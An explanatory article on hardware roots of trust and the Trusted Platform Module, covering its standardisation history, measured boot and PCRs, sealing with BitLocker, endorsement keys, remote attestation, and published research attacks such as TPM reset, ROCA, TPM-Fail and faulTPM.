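# Hardware Roots of Trust: The Trusted Computing Group and the TPM

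## What a root of trust is, and how the TPM was standardised

A hardware root of trust is a component that a computer's other security claims depend on and that nothing else in the machine can check. The most widespread example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that holds cryptographic keys, stores a record of the software a computer has started, and signs reports of that record. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, writes the TPM standard. Companies such as Infineon, Intel and AMD build TPMs to that standard, and Microsoft has required one for Windows 11 since its release in 2021.

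### Why software is not enough

Any program that inspects the computer it runs on relies on that computer for its information. A virus scanner gets its list of files and running programs from the operating system. Malicious code that took control before the operating system loaded can falsify that list or alter the scanner itself. In theory, such code can hide almost perfectly from other software, as Pirker and Haas note in *A Brief Reflection on Trusted Platform Module Support*. A second scanner that checks the first has the same weakness.

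Wiseman (2004), an Intel security architect, drew the usual conclusion in his briefing *TCG Update for ISPAB* that the root has to be hardware, because one cannot rely on a software system to validate itself. He added that buyers should not take the PC maker's or chip maker's word either, and that independent parties must certify the TPM.

Hardware moves the stopping point of the regress to a component that is harder to alter, but everyone who relies on the machine still has to trust that component without proof. The Trusted Computing Group's main specification, the *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), defines a root of trust as a part of the system that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The definition describes this dependence but gives no assurance that a particular chip deserves to be trusted.

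The group also defines "trust" narrowly, as an expectation of behaviour. The specification gives the example that we expect a bank to behave like a bank and a thief to behave like a thief. By this definition, a computer is trusted if an observer can identify its hardware and software and therefore predict its behaviour. Whether that behaviour is acceptable is a separate judgement, so a machine running well-known spyware could be trusted and still be unacceptable.

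The TCG divides the work among three roots. The root of trust for measurement takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs, the root of trust for storage keeps those fingerprints safe, and the root of trust for reporting signs them for others to read. A TPM provides the roots for storage and reporting. Measurement starts outside it, in the first code that the main processor executes. Wiseman listed the idea that the TPM does the measuring among the common misconceptions. The PC measures the software and sends the results to the TPM, which cannot interpret them or reset the machine. The Trusted Computing Group's own *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* (2025) is less clear on this than Wiseman's accurate account, because it describes a TPM that reviews the device's health and a start-up that halts on a mismatch. If a start-up halts, other code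 has halted it, perhaps because the TPM did not release a key.

### The cryptographic terms

A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody can feasibly recover the input from the output, so the value serves as a fingerprint. A *key pair* consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Only the private key can decrypt data encrypted with the public key. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are common methods for making key pairs. Elliptic-curve cryptography is newer and uses shorter keys. The holder of a private key can compute a *signature* from a message, usually from its hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person or device.

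Hash functions typically fail when somebody finds a *collision*, two different inputs with the same output. If one input is harmless and the other harmful, that person can obtain a signature on the harmless one and attach it to the harmful one. For a sound hash of *n* bits, finding a collision by trial takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts. SHA-1, the hash in the early TPMs, has a 160-bit output, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 attempts.

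### From alliance to corporation

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) on 11 October 1999. The TCPA (1999) made a commercial argument, citing a forecast that business-to-business trade on the internet would grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003, and complaining that companies had no standard set of hardware functions on which to base trust in their PCs. The founders were looking into secure storage, random numbers for making keys, electronic signing, and checks that would extend below the operating system to the start-up firmware. They also promised that a computer's owner would "maintain complete control over information contained by the system", but critics soon doubted this.

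The alliance had aimed for a proposal by the second half of 2000. Version 1.0 appeared on 30 January 2001, according to *IBM, Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (Bekker, 2001). Jim Ward of IBM suggested at the time that content providers such as Bloomberg might use the reporting function to make sure customers did not redistribute their material. So from the start, the party relying on the report might be someone other than the computer's owner.

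Sales were slow. Two years later IBM had shipped millions of modules, which typically cost about $5 each, but in *New group aims to secure PCs, PDAs, cell phones*, Merritt (2003) found no other company known to be producing PCs with them.

On 8 April 2003 AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft launched the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) to replace the alliance. Ward, now the TCG's chairman, told Tech Monitor that the alliance's steering committee had needed unanimity, so one or two dissenters could block a decision, though he said this rarely happened. Tech Monitor reported that the new group needed only two thirds of its membership to agree, but the TCG's *Introduction and brief technical overview* (2003) gives the vote to the board of directors. The alliance was also replaced because its members had only to disclose relevant patents, whereas TCG members had to license them on reasonable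 and non-discriminatory terms.

Fisher (2003) reported in *Trusted Computing Group Forms* that most of the alliance's roughly 200 members learned of the handover from a mass e-mail on the morning of the announcement, and then had to decide whether to pay annual dues of $7,500 to $50,000. Microsoft also had a technical interest in a new specification. Its product manager Mario Juarez told Tech Monitor that TPM 1.1 did not suit Palladium, the company's planned secure mode for Windows, and that version 1.2 probably would. He denied that this was why the group had formed.

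Sources give two founding dates for the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) because the group counts its anniversaries from the start of the earlier alliance, the TCPA. According to its *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), the TCG itself was founded in spring 2003 and adopted the specifications that the TCPA had developed.

### TPM 1.1b and 1.2

TPM 1.1b was the first version to reach many computers. The alliance published it in 2002, and by July 2003 Atmel, Infineon and National Semiconductor were selling chips. It could generate and store RSA keys and report on how the computer had started. Cost shaped nearly all the other design decisions. Arthur and Challener explain in *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0* that the designers moved every function they could off the chip and into software, and left manufacturers to compete on resistance to physical attack.

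The TPM's designers did not require symmetric encryption, the faster kind in which one key both encrypts and decrypts, because it would have raised the cost and caused trouble with export controls. Everything the TPM had to encrypt therefore had to fit into a single operation with a 2,048-bit RSA key, which can hold at most 256 bytes. David Challener recalls in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) that he and David Grawrock, the chair of the TPM work group, counted bits at a blackboard one evening and found they had about three left over.

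Arthur and Challener date the development of TPM 1.2 to 2005–2009. That can only refer to its later revisions, since Wiseman told his audience in June 2004 that the group had announced the specification in late autumn 2003. Most of the changes were repairs to things that had gone wrong in use:

- Five or six vendors had built chips with five or six interfaces, each needing its own driver. Version 1.2 standardised the software interface and, for the most part, the pins.
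- Nothing in 1.1b stopped an attacker from trying one password after another. Version 1.2 required protection against such guessing.
- PC makers had shipped the TPM's certificate on the hard disk, and IT departments routinely erased the disk on delivery. Version 1.2 added a little permanent memory on the chip, usually about 2 kilobytes, where the certificate could survive.
- Privacy groups had objected that nobody was running the intermediary services meant to keep a TPM anonymous. Version 1.2 added a second method, direct anonymous attestation, that did not need them.

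The group kept version 1.2 compatible with software written for 1.1b, which added many special cases to an already difficult text. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published version 1.2 as ISO/IEC 11889 in May 2009.

### SHA-1 and the redesign

In the early 2000s the TPM's designers chose SHA-1 over the more common MD5 because it was stronger. They were lucky, since weaknesses in MD5 came to light soon afterwards. But they also wrote SHA-1 into every part of the specification. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a mathematical shortcut for finding SHA-1 collisions. By Arthur and Challener's figures, it cut the work from about 2^80 operations to 2^63, a factor of roughly 130,000. A purpose-built machine had already broken a 56-bit cipher by brute force in 1998, so 63 bits left little safety margin.

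The attack did not break the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* reviewed the chip's uses of the hash and found that random values and fixed data formats kept an attacker from exploiting collisions in all but one case. The exception was a signing command in which the designers had mixed in a value from outside the TPM's control. The group was assessing its own design, though it did admit a mistake. The deciding factor was the expectation that attacks on an algorithm only improve.

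At first the TCG wanted only to add a field to each data structure identifying the hash algorithm in use, so that a later algorithm could replace SHA-1. This is called *algorithm agility*. But a SHA-1 hash takes 20 bytes and its usual successor, SHA-256, takes 32, and structures with three bits to spare had no room for the larger hash. Splitting the structures across several RSA operations would have been too slow, and longer RSA keys would have made the chip slower and more expensive. The work group therefore adopted what was already common industry practice, encrypting the data with a symmetric key and using the asymmetric key to encrypt only that short symmetric key. This allowed structures of any length. Since the size limit and compatibility with TPM 1.2 were both gone, the designers rebuilt the rest of the specification.

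TPM 2.0, which the group first published in 2013, supports a range of hashes and elliptic-curve keys alongside RSA. TPM 1.2 had a single hierarchy, a tree in which each key protects the keys below it, while TPM 2.0 has separate hierarchies for the computer maker's firmware, the owner, and the endorsement keys that identify the chip. The keys at the top of each hierarchy are derived from its own secret random seed. Because the firmware has its own hierarchy, it can use the TPM even if the operating system doesn't support the TPM.

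The specification came to include executable code. David Wooten, an editor from Microsoft, wrote an emulator alongside the text so that engineers could settle a doubtful passage by running the code. Pirker and Haas describe two memory errors found in the reference code in 2023, which every product built on it had inherited.

The TCG now publishes a general library of functions and, for each type of device, a *profile* that specifies which of those functions a maker must include. TPM 2.0 became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889:2015.

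### Kinds of TPM, and how many there are

A TPM need not be a chip of its own. The Trusted Computing Group distinguishes five kinds:

| Kind | What it is | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A separate chip | Makers design it to resist physical tampering |
| Integrated | Dedicated hardware inside a chip with other functions | Resists software bugs, with no special design against tampering |
| Firmware | Code in a protected part of the processor | Isolation from the other programs on the processor |
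| Software | An emulator | Little; useful for prototypes and testing |
| Virtual | A TPM that a cloud system provides to each virtual machine | Depends on the system that provides it |

The Trusted Computing Group ranks discrete TPMs as the most secure type, but this ranking is based only on the chip itself. A discrete TPM exchanges data with the processor over wires on the circuit board, and researchers have read disk-encryption keys from those wires.

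IBM was the first to put TPMs in PCs, followed by HP and Dell. Arthur and Challener write that by 2005 it was hard to find a commercial PC without one. Most servers got them some years after 2008. Few people used them, and as late as 2024 Pirker and Haas found that only a small number of applications did, the best known being BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. TPM 2.0 became a normal part of home PCs only when Microsoft required it for Windows 11. The TCG put the number of devices with a TPM at over two billion in August 2025. A year later it was still using the phrase "more than a billion devices" in press releases, for all its technologies together. It had used similar wording in 2019, so the lower figure looks out of date.

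### The post-quantum test

Arthur and Challener record the hope that 2.0 would be the last major TPM specification. Quantum computers challenge that hope because a sufficiently large one would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which every TPM relies on for its identity and signatures. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST finalised replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The Trusted Computing Group announced in *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (March 2026) that version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 library supports both of these post-quantum cryptography (PQC) algorithms.

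On paper, agility worked, since the TCG replaced the most basic algorithms in the design without needing a TPM 3.0. But it had to add much more than two new identifiers. ML-DSA signs a whole message, whereas the older methods sign a hash, so the TCG had to add signing commands that accept a message in pieces. ML-KEM also required its own commands. Size was a problem again, because an ML-DSA signature at the middle strength takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 256 for 2,048-bit RSA. Version 1.07 of the PC profile therefore enlarges the channel between the processor and the TPM, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*.

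An agile specification lets manufacturers build new algorithms into future TPMs, but it does nothing for a TPM already soldered to a board. Even ordinary revisions spread slowly. Pirker and Haas examined seven physical computers, and none reported the library revision that the TCG had published in November 2019. One had a 13th-generation Intel processor, from a line that went on sale about three years later.

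The TCG's guidance of 24 August 2026 takes this gap into account. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) defines a "PQC-ready" TPM as one that fully meets profile 1.07, including support for ML-DSA at one of its two higher strengths. The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) clarified the strength requirement because an error in the profile could have suggested that the lowest strength was enough. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM does not yet meet the profile but can do so through a secure update in the field.

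The update process must itself be quantum-safe, which is the hardest condition to meet. If a chip relies on an RSA signature to verify new firmware, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the maker's signature and install their own firmware. A TPM that checks updates this way does not qualify, however much spare memory it has. No certificate was available to buyers in August 2026 because the TCG was still revising its certification programme. The label covers only the TPM, and the TCG warns that the rest of the platform may have its own post-quantum requirements.

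## Measured boot: how a computer records what it has started

A PC starts in stages, and the program running at each stage loads the next program. In measured boot, each program computes a hash of the next one and sends that hash, called a measurement, to the TPM before passing control on.

1. The processor runs the core root of trust for measurement (CRTM), the first part of the start-up firmware. The CRTM measures itself and the rest of the firmware. It is the root of trust for measurement, since no earlier code could have measured it.
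2. The firmware, called UEFI on modern PCs, prepares the memory and devices. It measures its settings, the drivers it loads and finally the bootloader, a small program that finds and starts the operating system.
3. The bootloader measures the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and starts it.
4. The kernel and the first services can continue the chain with measurements of their own.

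The order matters because the firmware sends the bootloader's hash to the TPM before the bootloader runs. A malicious bootloader can send a false measurement of the kernel, but it cannot remove the entry about itself. The record is therefore reliable up to and including the first malicious component, and anything after that may be false.

### Registers and event log

The TPM keeps the measurements in 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs). No command writes a value into a PCR directly. Software can only extend it, and the TPM then computes:

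`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

H is a hash function, and || joins the two values end to end. With SHA-256, the register stays 256 bits long however many measurements go into it. Registers 0 to 15 return to zero only when the TPM resets, which should happen only when the whole machine restarts.

Different registers record different parts of the start-up, so a change of settings, for example, does not alter the record of the code. The assignments below combine those in *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, and *PCR Boot Events*, from the VPN software project strongSwan.

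| PCR | What it records |
|---|---|
| 0 | The CRTM and the firmware's code |
| 1 | The firmware's configuration |
| 2, 3 | Additional drivers and their configuration |
| 4, 5 | The boot manager, its configuration and the disk's partition table |
| 6 | Data specific to the computer's maker |
| 7 | Secure Boot settings and the certificates that approved what ran |
| 8–15 | The operating system |
| 16 | Debugging |
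| 17–22 | A dynamic root of trust, which starts a new chain of measurement on a machine that is already running |
| 23 | Applications |

A final PCR value does not show which components were measured, so the computer keeps an event log in ordinary memory that lists each measurement in order with a description. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) defines what the firmware measures, how it logs the result and which register it extends.

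To check a log, a verifier repeats the extend operations on the log's entries and compares the results with the register values in a signed quote. If someone has changed, removed or reordered the entries for a register, the values no longer match. The log can therefore be stored outside the TPM, even though any privileged program could edit it there.

### A toy register

A small example shows why the rule needs a hash. Suppose the register holds a number from 0 to 96 and starts at 0. Each measurement m updates it by the formula new = (31 × old + m) mod 97, where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97.

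- Measurements 5 and then 8 give 5, then 31 × 5 + 8 = 163, which leaves 66.
- The same measurements in the opposite order give 8, then 31 × 8 + 5 = 253, which leaves 59.
- If an attacker has altered the first component so that its measurement is 7, the register goes to 7, then 31 × 7 + 8 = 225, which leaves 31.

So the register reflects both the content and the order of what ran, and because a component was altered, it holds 31 instead of 66. But the attacker's code is now running and can extend the register again. The attacker needs a value m for which 31 × 31 + m leaves a remainder of 66. 31 × 31 is 961, which leaves 88, so m can be 75, because 88 + 75 = 163, which leaves 66. After this extend the register holds 66, and the attacker can present a log that lists only 5 and 8.

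The toy fails because anyone can rearrange its rule to solve for m. Nobody knows how to do this for SHA-256, so the attacker would have to guess measurements until one produced the required value, which takes about 2^256 attempts. Collisions take far fewer attempts to find, but they do not help here because the attacker has to produce one particular value.

The hash prevents only this attack. An attacker who can reset the register to 0 can still get the expected value, 66 in this example, by extending it with 5 and 8, whatever rule the register uses.

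### Recording and refusing

In verified boot, known on PCs as Secure Boot, each component checks the next one's signature at the same handovers and halts the start-up if the signature is invalid. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, call the result a chain of trust, as opposed to measured boot's chain of measurements. Measured boot alone does not stop malware from starting. The only consequence is a different number in a register, which matters if somebody examines it or a key depends on it.

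Secure Boot needs no outside party, but it accepts any software with a valid signature, including old versions with known flaws. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the BlackLotus malware got past it using a vulnerable bootloader that was still properly signed. Measured boot records exactly which version ran, but someone has to know which hashes to expect. Computers often use both, and PCR 7 connects them by recording how Secure Boot was configured and whose certificate it relied on.

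### Sealing, and how an update locks the owner out

Sealing lets the TPM check the registers without a remote verifier. Software gives the TPM a secret and a list of PCR values, and the TPM later releases the secret only if the registers hold those values.

BitLocker uses sealing to unlock a Windows disk without a password. By default it seals the disk's master key to PCRs 7 and 11, according to Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*. The TPM releases the key only if PCR 7 matches the usual Secure Boot state and PCR 11 has not been extended. Once Windows has the key, it extends PCR 11 so that no program that runs later can obtain the key in the same session. If a thief starts the laptop from a USB stick with another operating system, PCR 7 should hold a different value and the TPM should not release the key.

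The TPM only compares numbers, so it cannot distinguish an attack from maintenance. Microsoft spent much of 2026 replacing Secure Boot certificates that were due to expire from June, along with the Windows boot manager. At the first restart after the 14 April update, a limited number of machines required the BitLocker recovery key, a backup that the owner should have stored elsewhere. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5083769 (OS Builds 26200.8246 and 26100.8246)* (2026) lists five conditions that all had to hold. The main one was that an administrator had explicitly included PCR 7 in the sealing policy on a machine where Windows reported that binding to PCR 7 was not possible. Home computers were unlikely to meet these conditions.

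The machines asked for the key only once, but an owner who could not find it lost access to the disk even though nobody had attacked it. Microsoft's later fix stops the affected machines from installing the new boot manager, so they keep the old one until an administrator changes the policy or works around it. On Windows Server 2025 the fault lasted until June, according to Clubic's *Deux mois plus tard, Microsoft corrige enfin le bug Windows qui déclenchait* (2026), a French news report. Administrators can avoid the problem by suspending BitLocker before such an update and resuming it afterwards, which seals the key to the new values, but the TPM does not protect the disk while BitLocker is suspended.

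### When the first code is dishonest

All of this depends on the CRTM sending the correct first measurements. Ideally it sits in read-only memory, where nobody can change it. In *BIOS Chronomancy* (2013), Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues examined the CRTM of a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop and found that it did not meet the Trusted Computing Group's requirements. It was in rewritable memory with the firmware it was supposed to measure, so anyone who could infect the firmware could also alter the code that would have reported the infection. Changing 51 bytes was enough to make the laptop send the TPM the measurements of clean firmware while running an infected copy.

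The TPM worked correctly throughout, extending its registers with the false values it received. Dell was not unusual, since every CRTM the researchers had seen was in rewritable firmware. They proposed having the firmware run a timed check of itself, reasoning that the check would take measurably longer if the code also had to hide a change.

Many newer processors check the first firmware themselves before running it. Intel Boot Guard and AMD's equivalent check its signature against a key that the manufacturer has permanently burned into the chip. This makes the 2013 attack much harder, but the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) warns that authentic, signed firmware can still contain bugs. An attacker may be able to reinstall an old signed version with a known bug. The burned-in key also limits what a later owner can do with the hardware.

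### Resets and false measurements

The extend rule protects a record only if the TPM and the computer restart together. With a discrete TPM, an attacker can sometimes restart the chip alone. Bernhard Kauer, a security researcher, reported in 2007 that he and his colleagues had found this flaw in a version 1.1 TPM three years earlier.

Werling and his co-authors showed that the reset attack still worked on TPM 2.0. They took a Lenovo laptop and a desktop PC, both running Windows 11 with BitLocker's default settings, and started their own operating system on each. They then reset the TPM while the computer kept running and extended the empty registers with the measurements of a normal Windows start-up, and the TPM released the disk key. Each attack required less than ten minutes of physical access and almost no equipment.

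The values are not secret, so a stronger hash would make no difference. Encrypting the traffic between processor and TPM doesn't help either, because the attacker controls the operating system and can open their own encrypted session. A recent Linux defence, described in a talk at the Southern California Linux Expo (2026), uses a special TPM key to protect the kernel's communication with the chip. The key changes at every reset, which can reveal the attack to software that was already running. But Werling and colleagues point out that an attacker who runs their own Linux can switch the defence off.

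A PIN stops the attack, since the TPM then requires something the thief doesn't know. The paper also recommends TPMs inside the processor, which have no exposed connection to tamper with. Researchers have broken some of those too, by disturbing the processor's power supply, and in that case even a PIN did not protect the disk. Internal TPMs still seem safer in the sense that they leave less within an attacker's easy reach. The paper cites work from 2024 that reset a discrete TPM using software alone, without opening the case.

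An attacker can also leave the TPM running and interfere with what reaches it. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* (2018) presented a device that sits on the wires between the processor and the TPM and can undermine measured boot, attestation and sealing. The Trusted Computing Group's data-centre guidance, a draft issued for comment in May 2026, acknowledges this threat. It explains that the attacker has to suppress the true measurements or divert them to a second TPM, because adding false ones to them would only leave the register with a value that nobody expects. On some servers a programmable chip sits between the processor and the TPM, so an attacker who took control of that chip remotely might not need physical access to the machine.

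As a remedy, the draft proposes an authenticated channel and a second root of trust inside the processor's package. The second root keeps its own measurements of the early firmware and records which TPM the firmware communicated with. A remote verifier then checks the records from both the TPM and the second root. The draft does not address attacks that open the chip packages or exploit unknown bugs in the intended software.

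### What a hash leaves out

Even an accurate measurement identifies a piece of software but doesn't describe what it does. Someone must have worked that out beforehand, and may have missed something. In a case like BlackLotus, PCR 4 would record the vulnerable bootloader, but only a verifier who knew that this version was dangerous would object. PCR 7 is even less informative, because it holds the same value for the flawed and repaired versions if the Secure Boot settings and signing certificate are the same.

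A measurement also describes a component just before it runs. If an attacker later changes that component in memory, the register stays the same. This is a practical concern for firmware, because malware such as CosmicStrand altered the firmware's service tables to inject code into the operating system.

Peacock, a tool that Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues built, records how software uses those services during start-up and relies on the TPM to protect the record. It detected four known families of firmware malware, including BlackLotus. But its recorder has to be part of the firmware and load before any third-party driver, so Peacock depends on trustworthy early start-up code as much as measured boot does.

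Linux can continue measuring after start-up with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as the running system uses them and extends PCR 10. This covers much more software. But IMA still measures files, and an attacker who hijacks a running program through a bug doesn't change the program's file.

### What real systems measure: TPMSpy

The attacks above assume that a system's normal measurements are known and stable. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, checked whether that is true of Linux. They could not rely on the event log alone, because the system being tested wrote it. They ran each system in a virtual machine with a software TPM and placed their program, TPMSpy, on the channel between the two. The program copied every command without changing anything inside the virtual machine, and they compared the copy with the system's own log.

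They concentrated on systemd, which most major Linux distributions use to start their services. It is one of the few programs that document which registers they extend. They tested versions 245 to 258, released from 2020 to 2025, and started each version 1,000 times on the NixOS distribution. They also examined Ubuntu, three releases of Fedora, and Windows 11.

The copied commands agreed with the systems' logs for the basic installations, except for IMA's measurements. The documentation was less reliable. It did not mention until 2021 that systemd's bootloader had been measuring the kernel's start-up options into PCR 8 since 2016. Version 251 of the bootloader moved this measurement to PCR 12 to avoid a conflict with another bootloader, which Ubuntu and Fedora use by default. Those two systems therefore extend PCRs 8 and 14, while Windows has its own pattern in PCRs 11 to 14. Lacko and Švenda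 found no common pattern, so a verifier needs separate rules for each system and often for each version.

More serious problems appeared when they turned on the newer security features, which combine the kernel and its initial files into one image and measure the encrypted disk's key. On Fedora 43, an expected measurement in PCR 12 was missing. The disk key's measurement in PCR 15 appeared only after they explicitly enabled it, and even then the main event log did not include it or the later measurements in PCR 11. Systemd had written its entries to a separate file. IMA keeps a third list, partly because it can produce hundreds of entries and space for the main log is limited.

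A verifier that replays only the main log will therefore calculate values that differ from those in the quote, and will have to reject a healthy machine. It can avoid this if it is programmed to request the other files too.

Lacko and Švenda conclude that the inconsistencies also prevent reliable unlocking of disks encrypted with LUKS, the standard disk encryption system on Linux. They do not describe a failed unlocking in their experiments, but the mechanism is the same one that affected BitLocker users. If a key is sealed to a value that includes a certain measurement, and that measurement is missing, the TPM does not release the key.

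TPMSpy can find a measurement missing from the log, but not a component that nobody measured. Such a component sends no command to the TPM and adds no entry to the log, so the log and the quote still agree. To detect it, Lacko and Švenda suggest working out from the program code what a system should measure, or checking that the system measures every piece of code it loads into memory.

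## Endorsement keys and remote attestation: why a distant party can believe the report

Any program can send false register values and event logs over a network. A distant verifier therefore needs the TPM's signature on the register values and a reason to believe that the signing key belongs to a real TPM. The endorsement key (EK), a key pair that identifies one TPM, provides that reason.

### The endorsement key

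A TPM 2.0 chip can derive its EK from the secret seed of its endorsement hierarchy. The same seed and parameters always give the same key, so the TPM can recreate the EK instead of storing it. Alternatively, the manufacturer can generate the key pair in the factory and inject it into the chip.

Early specifications required the chip to generate its own EK. Later ones allowed the key to be generated outside the chip and injected, because making an RSA key involves a random search for two large prime numbers, as Svenda, Dufka and colleagues explain in *TPMScan* (2024). This takes a discrete TPM seconds on average but can take minutes, and the whole production batch waits for the slowest chip. Injection avoids the wait, but it means that the private key has existed outside the chip.

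The maker then signs an EK certificate stating that this public key belongs to one of its genuine TPMs. Microsoft's *Processing Rules for Key Attestation Based on Certificates* require a certifying service to check that the certificate leads back to a root the service trusts and matches the key in the request.

The TPM signs its reports with separate attestation keys (AKs), and an owner can create a different one for each verifier. If the TPM signed them with the EK instead, every verifier would see the same permanent public key, and verifiers could combine their records to track the machine. The usual EK is therefore restricted to decryption.

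### Enrolling an attestation key

A new AK has no certificate, so a verifier cannot distinguish it from a key that ordinary software has just made. A certifying service closes this gap. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) gives the usual procedure:

1. The computer sends the service its public AK and its EK certificate.
2. The service checks the certificate and returns an encrypted secret.
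3. The TPM decrypts the secret, and the computer sends it back.
4. The service issues a certificate for the AK.

The encryption in step 2 ties the two keys together. The service picks a random seed and computes

`K = KDF(seed, name of AK)`

The service uses a key derivation function (KDF) to compute an encryption key, K, from a seed and the AK's name, which is a hash of the AK's public key and attributes. It encrypts the seed to the EK and encrypts the secret with K. Only the TPM with that EK can recover the seed, and it then computes K from the name of the key actually loaded. If the computer named one key in its request and loaded another, the TPM computes a different K and the decryption fails.

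The service should also check the AK's attributes and accept only a key that cannot leave its TPM and is "restricted". The TPM starts each of its own reports with a fixed 32-bit marker, and it will not use a restricted key to sign outside data that begins with that marker. Without this rule, a program could write a false report and have the TPM sign it.

### The quote

Once the AK has a certificate, the verifier can ask for a quote:

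1. The verifier sends a fresh random number and a list of the PCRs it wants.
2. The TPM uses the AK to sign that number, a hash of the chosen PCR values, its firmware version, its clock and a count of its resets.
3. The computer returns the signed quote with the PCR values, the event log and the AK's certificate.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the number. It then replays the log and decides whether it accepts the software listed there.

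The fresh number prevents the computer from reusing an old quote made before an infection. The verifier can use the reset count to check whether the machine has restarted since the last quote.

### Two ways to protect privacy

When a service certifies AKs, verifiers see only the AKs and cannot link two of them to the same machine. But the service sees the EK along with each AK, so its records can be used to identify the machine behind every report. The Trusted Computing Group describes a partial remedy in which the computer sends its own EK certificate mixed with several other genuine ones. The service encrypts the same secret to the key in each certificate and learns only that one of those machines replied.

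Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proposed a different method, Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), in 2004. The TPM holds a secret number *f*. An issuer, which may be the TPM's maker, checks the EK once and signs *f* without learning it. For each later report, the TPM and the computer produce a zero-knowledge proof that the TPM holds a secret signed by the issuer. The proof convinces a verifier that this is true and reveals nothing else. Even if the issuer and the verifier cooperate, they cannot work out which TPM produced the proof.

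Complete anonymity would let one broken chip serve any number of impostors, so each DAA report also carries a pseudonym:

`N = ζ^f mod p`

The prime *p* is public. The base ζ comes either from a random value or from the verifier's name. If it comes from the name, a TPM always shows that verifier the same *N*, while other verifiers see values they cannot link to it. If someone extracts *f* from a chip and it becomes known, verifiers can compute the matching *N* and reject it.

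| Method | What the service or issuer learns | What a verifier learns | If they pool their records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying service | The EK and each AK it certified | The AK | They can identify the machine |
| Certifying service with mixed certificates | The AK and a group of possible EKs | The AK | They can narrow it down to the group |
| DAA | The EK, once | That a certified TPM signed, and a pseudonym | They still cannot identify the machine |

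None of these methods hides the event log, and an unusual combination of firmware and drivers may be enough to identify a computer.

DAA protects privacy better, but a verifier cannot assume that a TPM supports it. Svenda and colleagues found its TPM 2.0 version in 89% of the firmware they tested, and the PC profile no longer requires it. Nuvoton removed it from a recent firmware version, and two earlier versions produced DAA signatures that were not valid under any published revision of the specification.

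### What the verifier has to assume

A valid quote tells the verifier about a particular machine only if four premises hold:

1. The private keys exist only in the chip.
2. The maker certifies only genuine chips.
3. The AK is in the same chip as the EK.
4. The chip is in the machine that the verifier is asking about.

The verifier must also assume that the first measurement, on which measured boot depends, was accurate. A correct signature does not prove any of these assumptions, and researchers have found ways that most of them can fail.

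### Private keys outside the chip

In 2017 Nemec and colleagues described ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's chips generated RSA keys. The chips chose primes of a special form, which left so few possibilities that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one. For a 2,048-bit key this would take one processor core up to about 100 years, but an attacker can divide the work among thousands of cores. Infineon had used the method since 2004. Its TPM firmware up to version 7.61 was affected, and later versions generate keys differently. Updating the firmware does not repair existing keys, so owners also had to replace them.

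Svenda and colleagues had EKs from two TPMs with the affected firmware, and neither EK had the ROCA pattern, because Infineon had generated them outside the chips. This protected the two EKs but not RSA attestation keys that the chips generated themselves.

TPM-Fail, which Moghimi and colleagues presented in 2020, affected elliptic-curve keys in some Intel firmware TPMs and an STMicroelectronics discrete TPM. Each elliptic-curve signature uses a new secret number, and these TPMs' signing time varied slightly with that number. An attacker could recover the private key by timing about 1,300 signatures, and on Intel's TPMs this took 4 to 20 minutes. Both companies issued updates.

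In faulTPM (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues extracted the entire internal state of the firmware TPMs in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors by disturbing the supply voltage. An attacker with that state can copy the TPM's identity into an emulator and sign any PCR values. The weakness is in how the hardware reacts to voltage, so a firmware update does not easily fix it. The attack requires physical access, which may reassure a company worried about remote intruders but not a verifier that distrusts the machine's owner, who has that access.

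TPMScan covered much more of the market. Over seven years, Svenda and colleagues collected data on 78 firmware versions from six vendors: AMD, Infineon, Intel, Microsoft, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics. The vendors' source code is secret, so the researchers had the TPMs generate keys and signatures, typically 1,000 of each kind, and looked for patterns. They had elliptic-curve data for 45 of the versions.

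They could find injected EKs because each method of generating RSA keys favours certain values in a key's first byte. If an EK began with a value that never appeared among the chip's own keys, they concluded that it was generated outside the chip. They found injected keys in most of the Infineon firmware versions they could test and in one Nuvoton version. For one Infineon version they had 225 EKs, whose first bytes matched the pattern of keys from a Utimaco hardware security module, a device that organisations use to generate and protect keys.

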